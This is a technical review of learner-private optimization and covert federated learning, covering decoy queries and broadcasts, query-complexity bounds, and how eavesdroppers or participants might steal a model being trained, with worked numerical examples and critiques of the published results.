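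| Method, with ε = 2^(−20), δ = 2^(−10), L = 8 | Queries | Proved bounds on the minimum | What the adversary can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 20 | 20 | Always succeeds |
| Deterministic version, 2020 strategy | 28 | 22 to 28 | Succeeds for nearly every X*, but can't rule out eight separate possibilities |
| Bayesian version, 2020 strategy | 94 | 70 to 102 | Succeeds at most one time in eight |
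| Full grid | 1,048,575 | | Succeeds about one time in 1,000, the same as a blind guess |

### Unreliable answers and several unknown numbers

Answers in federated training would be less reliable than this. Xu and colleagues imagine a learner that broadcasts a single parameter and has each participant report only whether its data would move the parameter up or down. The learner takes the majority vote as its answer, which may be wrong if the sample of participants is limited.

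If each answer is correct with probability p, the number of queries needed for privacy still grows in proportion to L, but it also grows like 1/(p − 1/2)² as p approaches one half. Going from p = 0.6 to p = 0.55 roughly quadruples it. The learner can no longer be sure which piece contains X*, so it asks about each boundary many times. In the proof, it also hides among 7L pieces instead of L. To be right with probability 1 − 1/M, the learner needs additional queries in proportion to L log M, because its checking queries need decoys too.

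Privacy appears to require fewer extra queries when the learner searches for several numbers at once. Suppose the learner wants three numbers, each query concerns one of them, and L is still 8. Two candidates for each number make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the learner needs only one decoy search per number. By the approximate formula, each number takes 9 + 20 = 29 queries. The total is 87, which is 45 per cent more than the 60 needed for three open bisections. For a single number, the increase was more than 300 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the query overhead of privacy becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows.

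How encouraging this is for a model with a million parameters depends on what counts as theft. In this version, the adversary succeeds only if it comes within δ/2 of every parameter. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that a single parameter often has little predictive value. But a learner could meet this definition of privacy by hiding three parameters, with two candidates for each, and searching for the other 999,997 in the open. An adversary that learned those 999,997 would probably have a model almost as good as the original.

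### Convex functions and gradients

Participants in federated learning usually send back more than a direction, so Xu, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Learner-Private Convex Optimization*, let the learner see the full gradient at each query. The learner is now looking for the lowest point of an unknown convex function on the interval from 0 to 1. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so its gradient never decreases from left to right. The same mathematics applies to finding the lowest effective dose of a drug, where each query is a dose to test.

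A gradient can reveal far more than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the learner knows that the function is quadratic, so its gradient is a straight line. It queries 0.8 and 0.9 and gets gradients of 1.0 and 1.2. The line rises by 2 per unit, so it reaches zero at 0.8 − 1.0/2 = 0.3, which gives the learner the lowest point without a query near it. The learner could have used the same two queries for any quadratic, so the adversary learns nothing from them and privacy requires no extra queries.

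Xu and colleagues exclude such cases from the worst-case version of the problem by assuming a rich family of possible functions. For any function in the family and any interval around its lowest point, the family must contain others that have the same gradients outside the interval but reach their lowest points elsewhere inside it. Gradients outside the interval then show only the direction of the lowest point, as before, so the learner has to search close to it.

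With that assumption, the results resemble those for yes-or-no answers. In the worst-case version, called minimax, the learner needs at least 2L + log(δ/ε) − 2 queries. For the values in the example, the minimum is between 24 and 28. The extra queries add to the total rather than multiply it, so raising L by one adds at most about two queries.

In the Bayesian version, the function is drawn at random from a distribution that both sides know, and the learner again needs roughly L log(δ/ε) queries. L multiplies the length of the search, so each unit increase in L adds another whole search. As an example, Xu and colleagues use a family of functions based on the Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random increasing curves. One setting controls whether the gradient rises in a few big jumps or climbs almost steadily. The bounds contain constants that depend on this setting, so they don't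 give an exact range for the example.

Some locations of the lowest point are now more likely than others, which affects where the learner should put its decoys. If the learner is estimating an average hospital stay, a decoy search around 25 days won't fool the adversary. The learner therefore chooses L intervals that are equally likely to contain the answer and at least δ apart. In each interval that doesn't contain the answer, the learner draws a false answer from the same distribution. The adversary then has L equally plausible candidates.

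### Why the minimax promise is weaker

A method is minimax-private if each possible adversary does badly on at least one function. An adversary could find the right answer for nearly all functions, and the method would still count as private. A worst-case guarantee is normally the strongest kind because it covers every situation, but here the worst case favours the learner, because the adversary has to succeed in every situation.

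Xu and colleagues call this arguably the weakest guarantee. They suggest it suits settings where a conclusion must hold whatever the unknown facts are. A prosecutor, for example, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can't rely on assumptions about how likely it was. They expect the Bayesian version to be more relevant to federated learning and pricing. A competitor copying a model has no burden of proof and can take the most likely candidate, so the multiplicative cost is more realistic for theft.

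### The dispute over a definition that no method could meet

Tang, Ho and Liu had already moved from yes-or-no answers to convex functions in 2020. Their learner receives the function's value and gradient at each query, both with random noise. They write δ_adv for the highest chance of success the adversary is allowed, so δ_adv = 1/8 corresponds to L = 8.

Their main result is that privacy multiplies the number of queries by about 1/δ_adv. If the function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, and the learner wants to be within ε of its lowest point, the number of queries is of the order of

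1/(δ_adv × ε²).

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner needs about 10,000 queries to reach ε = 0.01 without privacy, and about 80,000 with δ_adv = 1/8. If ε measures only how far the function's value is from the minimum, ε² becomes ε, but the factor of 1/δ_adv stays.

They achieve this with a method modelled on replicated bisection. The learner divides the interval into 1/δ_adv sections and sends one query to each section in every phase. One query follows an ordinary optimisation algorithm, and the others are decoys.

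Xu, Xu and Yang objected to the original paper's definition of privacy, which required every adversary to have at most a δ_adv chance of guessing the lowest point, for every function. An adversary that ignores the queries and always guesses 0.3 is certain to be right when the lowest point is at 0.3, so no method could satisfy the definition. They added that this suggested errors in the paper's analysis and conclusions as well.

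The definitions differ in which functions the adversary has to fail on:

| Definition | When the adversary's chance must be at most 1/L |
|---|---|
| Minimax, Xu and colleagues | For at least one function |
| Bayesian | On average, over functions drawn from a known distribution |
| Tang and colleagues, original version | For every function |

In an April 2021 revision, Tang and colleagues accepted the point, credited the three critics and restricted the definition to "reasonable" adversaries, which excludes one that always guesses 0.3. A reasonable adversary chooses its guessing method in advance and starts out believing that every location is equally likely. It changes its beliefs only in response to the queries, and its updated beliefs must average out to the original ones. If several candidates seem equally likely, it picks one at random.

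The repair brings their definition close to the Bayesian one, since the adversary now reasons from a uniform distribution. Their finding that hiding the search multiplies the number of queries also agrees with the Bayesian results. But real thieves may know more than a reasonable adversary. A competitor in the same market knows roughly which prices are plausible, so decoys spread evenly over the whole range would protect the learner less than the formula implies.

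### From one number to a network

The proofs cover one unknown number, or several that don't affect one another. Xu and colleagues extend their 2021 results to separable functions, in which the error is a sum of terms that each contain one parameter. The learner can then search for each parameter separately. A neural network isn't separable, because the best value of one parameter depends on the others. Xu and colleagues describe the non-separable case as open and apparently challenging, even for convex functions. Tang and colleagues allow functions of several variables in their lower bound, but they leave open how the number of queries needed depends on the number of variables.

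A network's error isn't convex either. It can have many low points, and different parameters can produce the same outputs. A thief therefore only needs to find parameters that work about as well as the learner's, whereas the definitions here require the thief to come close to the learner's own parameters.

The adversary in these proofs sees no responses and has no data of its own, whereas a real participant can calculate its own response to every query it receives. In the earlier example, patients at the two clinics stay 4 and 8 days on average. If the learner ran its real search around 5 days and a decoy search around 20, each clinic would calculate from its own records that every decoy query was far too high, so both would know which search was real. Decoys can mislead only participants whose own data fits the false answer about as well as the true one.

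In federated learning, each query takes a round of training. Google trained its Japanese keyboard model in 3,000 rounds over 38 days. If privacy with L = 8 multiplied the number of rounds by eight, training would take about ten months. The learner might save time by sending real and decoy queries to different phones at once, but it would need more phones, and those receiving decoys would do work that didn't improve the model.

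### Work since 2021

Covert learning, a later approach that Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer introduced in 2021, drops the assumption that the adversary can't see the responses. As *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the learner chooses inputs and asks for an unknown function's value at each one, while the adversary sees both the inputs and the values. The learner tries to make this record look like something anyone could have produced from randomly chosen examples. If it succeeds, the adversary learns no more than it would have from random examples.

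Covert learning protects the learner only if the adversary has limited computing power and the function is hard to learn from random examples. Ordinary machine learning works because models can learn from examples, so covert learning offers it little protection. Anand and colleagues report that covert learning has produced few new algorithms. However, someone stealing a finished model through its prediction service can use the technique to choose queries that detectors can't distinguish from innocent ones.

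Anand and colleagues replace the assumption about computing power with a private source of information. In their simplest example, the learner wants a secret string of 100 bits. Each public example gives one equation about the bits, so 1,024 strings remain possible after 90 independent examples. The learner tests these strings against statistics from a private dataset that is too noisy to provide reliable examples. The adversary has seen only the public examples, so it has one chance in 1,024 of guessing the string. Most of their results concern quantum data, but a federated learner with its own records might do something similar by finishing the training in private. The last broadcast would then be further from the final model.

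Work closer to federated learning has moved away from exact bounds. In *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (2024), the learner pays for answers of varying quality, and the adversary sees the queries and payments but not the answers. The learner must collect enough useful answers within a limited number of queries, and at each step it chooses whether to send a real query or a decoy. *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (2023) takes a similar approach, which makes it possible to try decoys on neural networks.

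## Hiding a neural network among decoy broadcasts, 2023 to 2024

In *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness*, Adit Jain and Vikram Krishnamurthy of Cornell University test decoy broadcasts on a neural network, a case the earlier proofs don't cover. They consider query bounds hard to derive for a network's non-convex error, so they measure how well a thief's copy works instead of guaranteeing secrecy.

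Their example is a classifier that detects hate speech. Someone who spreads hate speech could join the training, copy the classifier, and train a text generator against it until the classifier no longer catches what the generator writes.

### Two training paths

The learner keeps two sets of parameters, x for the real model and z for a decoy. In each round it broadcasts one of them:

- After a real broadcast, the learner replaces x with x − μ × r, where r is the participants' combined gradient and μ is the step size. If too little data was available in that round, it discards the gradient and x stays the same.
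- After a decoy broadcast, the learner ignores what the participants send back. It replaces z with z − μ × r′, where r′ is a gradient that the learner has produced itself.

The decoy moves in gradient steps so that an eavesdropper can't identify the real model from the shape of its path. In these equations, however, the real broadcast repeats exactly after a failed round, while the decoy changes every time. An eavesdropper who received the same parameters twice could conclude that they were real. The learner could fix this by leaving the decoy unchanged equally often.

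The eavesdropper sees every broadcast but no responses. Jain and Krishnamurthy assume that it can sort the broadcasts into the two paths but doesn't know which path is real. It therefore uses the proportional-sampling rule from the earlier theory, which treats each path's share of the broadcasts as the probability that the path is real. It then takes the last broadcast on the more likely path as its copy.

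### Why most broadcasts must be decoys

Suppose the model is a single number, the average hospital stay, and the eavesdropper has no patient records. The real path approaches 5 days and the decoy path approaches 9. Over ten rounds the learner sends four real broadcasts and six decoys, in mixed order:

| Path | Broadcasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2, 3.5, 4.25, 4.63 | 40% |
| Decoy | 14, 11.5, 10.25, 9.63, 9.31, 9.16 | 60% |

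The eavesdropper trusts the decoy path and takes 9.16 as its copy. If the learner had sent six real broadcasts and four decoys, the eavesdropper would have taken 4.91, which is nearly right. Against this eavesdropper, hiding works completely when more than half the broadcasts are decoys and fails completely when fewer than half are.

The protection depends on the eavesdropper not knowing that decoys are always the majority, since one who knew would take the shorter path. In the earlier theory, the adversary does know the learner's method. The learner could make each path equally likely to be the longer one, but with two paths the eavesdropper would still have a one-in-two chance of picking the real one. Jain and Krishnamurthy mention adding more decoy paths, and suggest that future work consider an eavesdropper who infers the learner's policy from its behaviour.

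### Choosing what to send in each round

Participation varies from round to round, and a real broadcast is wasted if few participants are there to answer it. The learner should therefore send real parameters when many are available and decoys when few are. Jain and Krishnamurthy treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices when each choice affects the situation at the next one. It has four parts:

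- The state is the number of participants available and the number of real updates still needed.
- The action is to broadcast either the real parameters or the decoy.
- The privacy cost is a charge for each real broadcast, because it adds to what the eavesdropper knows.
- The learning cost is a charge at the end for every real update still missing. Each additional missing update costs more than the one before.

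Under the best policy, the learner sends real parameters when the number of updates it still needs reaches a threshold, and a decoy otherwise. A simplified case with one round left shows why. Suppose a real broadcast carries a privacy penalty of 2, and finishing b updates short carries a penalty of b². The chances of success below come from the hate-speech experiment.

| Updates missing | Saving from one more update | Expected saving, all participants present (95% chance of success) | Half present (43%) | A quarter present (10%) |
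|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.85 | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.75 | 2.15 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 21 | 19.95 | 9.03 | 2.10 |

A real broadcast is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds 2. This takes at least two missing updates if everyone is present, three if half are, and eleven if only a quarter are. Above these thresholds, a real broadcast is always worthwhile, because the saving grows with the number of missing updates while the privacy penalty stays fixed.

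Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that the same pattern holds over many rounds. They also consider a learner that has to retrain repeatedly, for example because users ask it to remove their data. If its average delay must stay within a limit, the best policy is a random mixture of two threshold policies.

The learner doesn't need to know in advance how participation will change. It can find good thresholds by trying slightly higher and lower values, comparing the results and moving towards whichever works better. This search needs only records of how many participants and how much data were available, so it can run alongside the training. In a test with repeated retraining, the thresholds it found were close to the exact ones. When all participants were present, the learner sent real parameters whenever any update was outstanding.

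### The hate-speech experiment

The data came from about 1.8 million public comments that human raters had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jain and Krishnamurthy classed the 144,334 comments that scored above 0.5 as toxic and drew an equal number of the others at random. They divided the data among 20 simulated participants, giving each 5,443 training comments and 1,443 validation comments.

The classifier used a small version of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text. BERT turned each comment into 128 numbers, which further layers used to classify the comment as toxic or not. Training used federated averaging over 45 rounds, with a target of 16 real updates. The learner discarded any round in which less than a quarter of the data was available. Jain and Krishnamurthy repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

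The researchers compared the threshold policy with a "greedy" learner that sends only real parameters until it has all its updates, and then sends decoys. They tested both against two eavesdroppers. One had a public dataset with no toxic comments, so it couldn't test which path detected toxic comments. The other's public dataset had 10 per cent toxic comments. The learner trained the decoy on this same dataset so that the decoy would do well if the eavesdropper tested it.

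| | No toxic examples | 10% toxic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner: eavesdropper's accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Greedy learner: learner's accuracy | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Threshold policy: eavesdropper's accuracy | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Threshold policy: learner's accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Half of the comments in the eavesdropper's test were toxic, so guessing would score 0.50, and a copy with an accuracy of 0.52 was almost useless. The 0.69 is weak evidence of even a partial theft, because the decoy had learned only from the eavesdropper's own dataset. The eavesdropper could probably have trained a similar model without the broadcasts. In both cases the learner lost at most three points of accuracy.

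### What an ordinary participant would receive

The eavesdropper in this experiment counts the broadcasts from all 45 rounds, but a participant receives only those from the rounds it joins. This difference matters because the learner tends to send real parameters when many participants are present.

The simulation had 5, 10 or all 20 participants in each round. From the published probabilities of moving between these levels, all 20 should be present in about 13 of the 45 rounds, 10 in another 13, and 5 in the remaining 19. A learner that sent real parameters in every round would need about 37 rounds to get 16 updates. If it used the rounds with full participation first and those with half participation next, it would need about 22:

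| Participants present | Real broadcasts | Decoys | Real broadcasts one participant receives | Decoys one participant receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 23 | 17 | 7 |

An eavesdropper who stayed connected throughout would receive 22 real broadcasts and 23 decoys, and would choose the wrong path. An average participant would receive 17 real broadcasts and 7 decoys, and would get the real model if it trusted the longer path. These are averages for an idealised policy, and the learner in the experiment may have chosen somewhat differently. But under any policy that saves real broadcasts for well-attended rounds, participants will receive a larger share of real parameters than the share across all broadcasts.

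The margin of 22 to 23 is also very thin. Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge in the published version of *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* that chance may leave too few decoys in a run. They add that the policy gains little when the share of rounds that must produce a real update is much higher than the share with good participation. In this experiment those shares were 36 per cent (16 of 45) and about 29 per cent with everyone present. An appendix gives the target as 20 real updates instead of 16. With the published probabilities, even a learner that never sent a decoy would average only 19.7 updates in 45 rounds, so a target of 20 would leave no rounds to spare for decoys.

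### Participants with data of their own

Jain and Krishnamurthy assume that the eavesdropper is independent of the participants. They admit that this is generally untrue in federated learning, where the eavesdropper is a participant, but accept it as an approximation because one participant among many has little influence on the training. The approximation is reasonable for influence, but a real participant also has data it can use to test both paths.

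Suppose one of the 20 participants in the hate-speech experiment is the thief. Its 1,443 validation comments are similar to everyone else's. The real model would classify about 1,169 of them correctly, and a decoy with an accuracy of 0.69 would classify about 996 correctly, so the thief would be very unlikely to choose the wrong one. With only 100 comments, it would still identify the real model about 98 per cent of the time, if the two models make their mistakes independently.

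The learner can defend against such tests by training the decoy on the thief's own data. This is possible if the thief has a public dataset and the learner knows which one, but not if the thief has a participant's private records, which the learner never sees. Jain and Krishnamurthy leave the case of a learner with incomplete knowledge of the thief's data to future research.

A better decoy would not solve the problem either, because a decoy that performed as well as the real model on data representing the whole task would be just as useful to the thief.

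Further tests, on handwritten digits, show how strongly the result depends on the eavesdropper's data. The learner again had 20 participants and wanted 30 real updates in 120 rounds. Jain and Krishnamurthy varied the size of the eavesdropper's dataset, relative to one participant's, and how evenly it covered the ten digits. The decoy again learned from that dataset. The eavesdropper's accuracy was:

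| Size of the eavesdropper's dataset | Two digits make up 99% | Two digits make up 90% | All digits equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a participant's | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| 40% | 45% | 91% | 97% |
| 100% | 63% | 92% | 97% |

Against a greedy learner, the same eavesdroppers reached 85 to 86 per cent. The decoys therefore greatly harmed an eavesdropper whose data consisted almost entirely of two digits, but they gave an eavesdropper with a balanced dataset a better model than it would otherwise have stolen. That model was also better than the learner's own, which scored 82 to 83 per cent. The eavesdropper did worse under the threshold policy in only 7 of the 27 combinations that Jain and Krishnamurthy tried with 20 participants.

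This doesn't mean that decoys make theft easier, because handwritten digits are easy to learn and an eavesdropper who can reach 97 per cent with its own data has no need to steal the model. On a harder task, a participant might have too little data to train a good model but enough to tell a good model from a bad one, as in the example with 100 comments. None of these tests includes an eavesdropper who scores both paths on private data and takes the better one.

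The scheme is therefore most convincing against someone who joins only to watch and has no relevant data, or only public data that the learner can guess. This might describe a free-rider, but it would not describe a hospital in a federation of five.

### The final parameters

Decoys protect the model only if the learner doesn't hand the finished version to the eavesdropper. Jain and Krishnamurthy suggest sending the final parameters over a separate, secure channel, which they describe as much costlier and less efficient than the ordinary broadcasts. The learner doesn't need this channel if it keeps the model on its own server, and the channel protects the parameters only until they arrive if the learner installs the model on users' devices.

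The last real broadcast is a more serious problem because it is readable and only one update behind the finished model. Sending the final version over a secure channel does not protect the learner if a thief has already worked out which path is real.

### The cost in rounds

Hiding added fairly few rounds in the hate-speech experiment, because many rounds had too few participants to be useful anyway and the learner filled them with decoys. The greedy learner would need about 37 rounds for its 16 updates, and the threshold policy had 45, or 23 per cent more. For the digits, with the same pattern of participation, the number of rounds rose from about 69 to 120.

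A learner whose rounds nearly all succeed has no spare rounds to fill with decoys, so it would need more than twice as many rounds in total. Google's Japanese keyboard model would take at least 76 days to train instead of 38, and more than half of the phones' work would go to updates that Google discarded. Jain and Krishnamurthy raise two ethical concerns: the extra energy use, and the possibility that someone might use the method to train a censorship system in secret.

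Doubling the number of rounds also protects only against an eavesdropper who assumes the longer path is the real one. Against a better-informed eavesdropper, Jain and Krishnamurthy expect the earlier bounds for convex problems, in which protection multiplies the number of queries, to hold as a loose minimum.

More accurate training makes hiding harder as well. Jain and Krishnamurthy's 2024 follow-up, *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization*, gives the number of real updates needed as

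M = max(4Fγ/ε, 8Fγσ²/ε²).

Here F is the gap between the starting error and its lowest possible value, γ limits how quickly the gradient can change, σ² measures the noise in the participants' responses, and ε is the largest average squared gradient that the learner will accept at the end. When noise dominates, halving ε quadruples M, so if the number of rounds is fixed, a learner that keeps lowering ε soon has to make most broadcasts real.

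Waiting for good rounds should also give better updates. Jain and Krishnamurthy report that a learner placing its 30 real broadcasts at random among 120 rounds reached 80.5 per cent accuracy on the digits, against 92.5 per cent with the threshold policy. However, their detailed results for 20 participants show about 92.5 per cent for the greedy learner and 81 to 83 per cent for the threshold policy. If those figures are right, the threshold policy was barely better than random placement, and hiding lowered the learner's accuracy by about ten points. With 50 participants, the drop was mostly 1 to 3 points.

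### Paying participants for better updates

In the follow-up, which appeared in May 2024, the learner can also offer participants incentives, such as money or faster service, to contribute more data. The eavesdropper sees the incentives and assumes that the learner offers more when the answer matters. It therefore weights each broadcast by the incentive offered, and estimates the probability that a path is real as that path's share of the total spent on incentives.

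The learner can use this to mislead the eavesdropper. Suppose the learner pays 1 unit for each of six real broadcasts and 3 units for each of three decoys. The decoys are only a third of the broadcasts but account for 9 of the 15 units spent, so the eavesdropper takes the decoy path to be the real one.

The privacy cost is now calculated exactly, as the logarithm of the ratio of the eavesdropper's new belief to its old one. Suppose the learner has spent 10 units, 4 of them on the real path, so the eavesdropper gives that path a probability of 0.4. Another real broadcast at a payment of 2 raises this to 6/12 = 0.5, which adds a privacy cost of log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 with natural logarithms. A decoy at the same payment lowers the probability to 4/12 and reduces the privacy cost by 0.18. The learner scales these amounts by the number of updates it still needs and by current participation. Jain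 and Krishnamurthy prove, under looser conditions than before, that the best policy is still a threshold.

They tested it on the same kind of comments, with 35 participants holding 689 comments each. The learner wanted 45 real updates in 100 rounds. Payments of 1, 2 and 3 persuaded participants to contribute 10, 40 and 80 per cent of their data. The averages over 100 runs were:

| Policy | Learner's accuracy | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Total payments |
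|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold policy | 90% | 54% | 254 |
| 2023 policy, always paying 3 | 89% | 53% | 290 |
| Greedy | 91% | 89% | 300 |
| Random choices | 52% | 53% | 190 |

The new policy hid the model about as well as the 2023 policy and cost 12 per cent less. The random learner also fooled the eavesdropper but failed to train a useful model.

The learner is unlikely to have got all 45 updates. According to the published success rates, a payment of 3 units produced a usable update at most 90 per cent of the time, and smaller payments produced no more usable updates per unit spent. So 45 updates would cost at least 150 units on average. That is 59 per cent of the 254 units spent, so the eavesdropper would have chosen the real path. Since the eavesdropper nearly always chose the decoy, the learner probably got 38 updates or fewer. The learner still reached 90 per cent accuracy, which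 suggests that it needed fewer than 45.

The follow-up keeps the 2023 paper's main assumptions that the eavesdropper is an insignificant part of the federation and sees every broadcast, and that the learner can train the decoy on an unbalanced dataset so that it withstands tests on public data. Weighting by payment also makes the eavesdropper easier to mislead, because it trusts a signal that the learner controls.

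### Discouraging eavesdroppers, and later work

Jain and Krishnamurthy end the follow-up by suggesting a way to deter eavesdroppers who arrive one after another. The learner would hide as much as possible from the early ones so that they gave up. Later eavesdroppers would see them leave and infer that watching was pointless, until eventually nobody watched, whether or not the learner was still sending decoys. This requires eavesdroppers to notice one another's departures, which seems unlikely if they are posing as ordinary participants.

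The idea comes from the theory of social learning, in which people act in turn and see one another's actions but not the private information behind them. Eventually they may all ignore their own information and copy the same action, which is called herding. Jain and Krishnamurthy applied this theory to systems that use language models to detect people who spread hate speech in *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* (2024). They also looked for ways to delay herding among such systems in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024). Neither paper develops the proposal about eavesdroppers.

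Their more recent work continues in that direction. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning research, lists a 2026 paper by Jain, Krishnamurthy and Yiming Zhang on groups of language models that answer questions together. No published reply seems to test the decoy scheme against a participant with representative data.

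## An outsider who intercepts updates, 2025

Jain and Krishnamurthy's eavesdropper sees every broadcast but none of the responses. Maity and Chakrabarti studied the reverse case in 2025. Their eavesdropper takes no part in the training. It taps one participant's uplink and intercepts some or all of that participant's updates, but never sees a broadcast. From these updates it estimates the participant's own model, meaning the parameters the participant holds after training on its data in a given round. Late in training, this model is usually similar to the learner's, unless the participant's data is unusual.

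Write v_t for the participant's model at the end of round t and v̂_t for the eavesdropper's estimate of it. Maity and Chakrabarti define protection as the expected squared distance between them:

protection = E‖v_t − v̂_t‖².

This measure adds up the squared errors in all the parameters. The E stands for an average over everything left to chance, such as which rounds the participant joins and which messages the eavesdropper catches. Zero means an exact copy. A copy with a large value can still be useful, since very different parameters can give the same outputs. Maity and Chakrabarti therefore also measured how accurately the eavesdropper's copy classifies pictures.

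### Whole models and changes

The learner can use whole retrained models or just the changes equally well, and both are the same size, but an eavesdropper gets very different information from each.

If participants send whole models, the eavesdropper keeps the latest one it caught. In the earlier example, clinic A's model is 3 after the first round, then 3.75 and 4.13, and it approaches 4.5. An eavesdropper who caught only the tenth message would have 4.497, and missing every later message would hardly matter. Poor reception only delays the theft, because the chance of catching nothing falls towards zero over many rounds if each round has any fixed chance of interception. With a 5 per cent chance per round, the eavesdropper has a 21 per cent chance of catching nothing in 30 rounds, but only 0.6 per cent in 100.

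If participants send only changes, the eavesdropper has to add them up, and it doesn't know what number to add them to. Suppose it guesses that training started at 0, when it really started at 2, and that it catches everything clinic A sends:

| Round | Broadcast | A's model after training | Change A sends | Eavesdropper's total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | +1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
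| 2 | 3.50 | 3.75 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.13 | −0.13 | 1.13 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 4.31 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 4.81 | 4.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 4.00 |

The eavesdropper's total becomes less accurate even though it intercepts every message A sends. Between rounds, the server averages A's model with B's, which raises A's starting point by 0.5 each time, and this change is not sent over A's uplink. Missing a message would add a further error, because no later message repeats the lost change.

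Maity and Chakrabarti classify SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging that corrects for differences between participants' data, inconsistently. Their introduction and conclusion list it among the methods that send changes, but the text in between lists it among those that send whole models. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) gives the algorithm. The participant takes the difference between the broadcast and its retrained model, rescales it, subtracts a correction term that came from the server, and sends the result. SCAFFOLD therefore belongs with the methods that send changes.

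### The error that perfect interception leaves

When the eavesdropper catches every change from a participant that joins every round, its error has two parts. Write w_s for the broadcast that opens round s and ŵ_1 for the eavesdropper's guess at the first one. Then

protection = E‖(w_1 − ŵ_1) + Σ (w_s − v_(s−1))‖²,

where the sum runs from s = 2 to t. The first term is the error in the guessed starting point. Each term in the sum is one move by the server, from the model the participant finished with in one round to the broadcast it received in the next. For clinic A in round 5, the error is 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4, so protection is 16.

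Either part can be small, and the two can cancel. An eavesdropper who guessed 4 as the starting point would have been exactly right in round 5 and wrong again in round 6. If all participants had the same data and trained identically, the server's average would equal each participant's own model, so the sum would be zero and only the starting point would protect the model.

That starting point is often public. The three US laboratories continued training Llama 3 from parameters that anyone can download, so an eavesdropper would have known w_1 exactly. In such a federation, the only protection against someone tapping one uplink comes from the server's changes to the shared model, and it is greatest when the participants' data differ a lot.

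An eavesdropper can do better than simple addition if it knows how the participants train. Each of A's changes is half the distance from the broadcast to A's own average, so when the change falls from 1 to 0.25, the broadcast must have risen by 1.5. By repeating this calculation, the eavesdropper can recover all the server's moves, and its only remaining error is in the starting point. In a neural network, the relation between parameters and changes is far more complicated, and I don't expect the method to work nearly as well.

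### The experiment on small pictures

Maity and Chakrabarti tested the eavesdropper on CIFAR-10 with LeNet-5, a small network designed to read handwritten digits. Eight participants trained it for 30 rounds. The participant's own model reached an accuracy of 55 to 63 per cent. The eavesdropper's copy settled at about 10 to 13 per cent, little better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes.

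A likely reason is that a network's parameters only work in combination, so changes computed for one set of starting parameters are of little use when added to another. Similarly, when McMahan and colleagues averaged networks that had started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. The interception result is therefore little evidence about how well an eavesdropper who knows the starting parameters would do.

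Maity and Chakrabarti also compared this protection with differential privacy and concluded that differential privacy is of limited use here. The comparison is hard to interpret because they set ε to 100. At that setting, one person's data can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^100, or about 10^43, so differential privacy guarantees practically nothing. Adding much more noise would presumably have hindered the eavesdropper more, but it would also have made the learner's model worse.

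In their follow-up, *Securing Model Weights Against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Federated Learning Using Quantization*, Chakrabarti and Maity (2026) have participants round their messages to a few bits and cap extreme values at a limit that adapts during training. They report that this protects both whole models and changes, even against the better-informed eavesdropper, who begins from a good starting point. In tests with up to 1,000 participants on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell nearly to that of guessing, while the learner's stayed within 4 per cent of what it reached without rounding.

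Rounding probably harms the server's model less than an eavesdropper's copy because the server averages messages from many participants, which cancels much of the rounding error. An eavesdropper who taps only one uplink can't average across participants. One who tapped every uplink, knew the starting point and knew how to decode the messages could repeat the server's calculation and get the same model.

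### A participant already has the starting point

Sending changes protects the model only if the eavesdropper doesn't know the broadcast, which participants receive. In round 5, clinic A has 4.81 on its own machine, while an outsider who has intercepted everything A ever sent has 0.41. Clinic A doesn't need to add up changes or guess where training began.

This kind of theft also doesn't depend on whether participants return whole models or changes, since the thief itself sends either one. Near-random accuracy for an outsider therefore gives a learner no reason to think its model is safe from the people training it.

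The two kinds of thief can also cooperate. Suppose an outsider taps both clinics. In the first round, A sends +1 and B sends +3. Their average, weighted by 300 and 100 records, is 1.5, which is how far the server's model moves. From then on, the outsider can reproduce every move and lacks only the starting point. A participant could supply that by sharing one broadcast, even an early one. A clinic that left the federation after the first round could also keep its copy up to date by tapping the others.

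| Thief | What it still lacks, without encryption | With encrypted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider on one uplink, whole models | The other participants' contributions | Reads nothing |
| Outsider on one uplink, changes only | The starting point and the server's moves | Reads nothing |
| Outsider on every uplink, changes only | The starting point | Reads nothing |
| Participant | The last round's update | Reads every broadcast it receives |

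An outsider who can tap an unencrypted uplink may well be able to tap the downlink too, and could then read the broadcasts and would not need the changes. For example, someone who controls a Wi-Fi access point handles traffic in both directions.

### Transport encryption

The usual remedy is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also secures web pages. Rescorla writes in *RFC 9846*, the current specification of TLS 1.3, that data sent over the connection is "only visible to the endpoints", even if an attacker controls the whole network. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* lists model theft as a possible aim of eavesdroppers and considers TLS effective against passive interception. It adds that eavesdroppers often exploit unsecured Wi-Fi or inadequate encryption.

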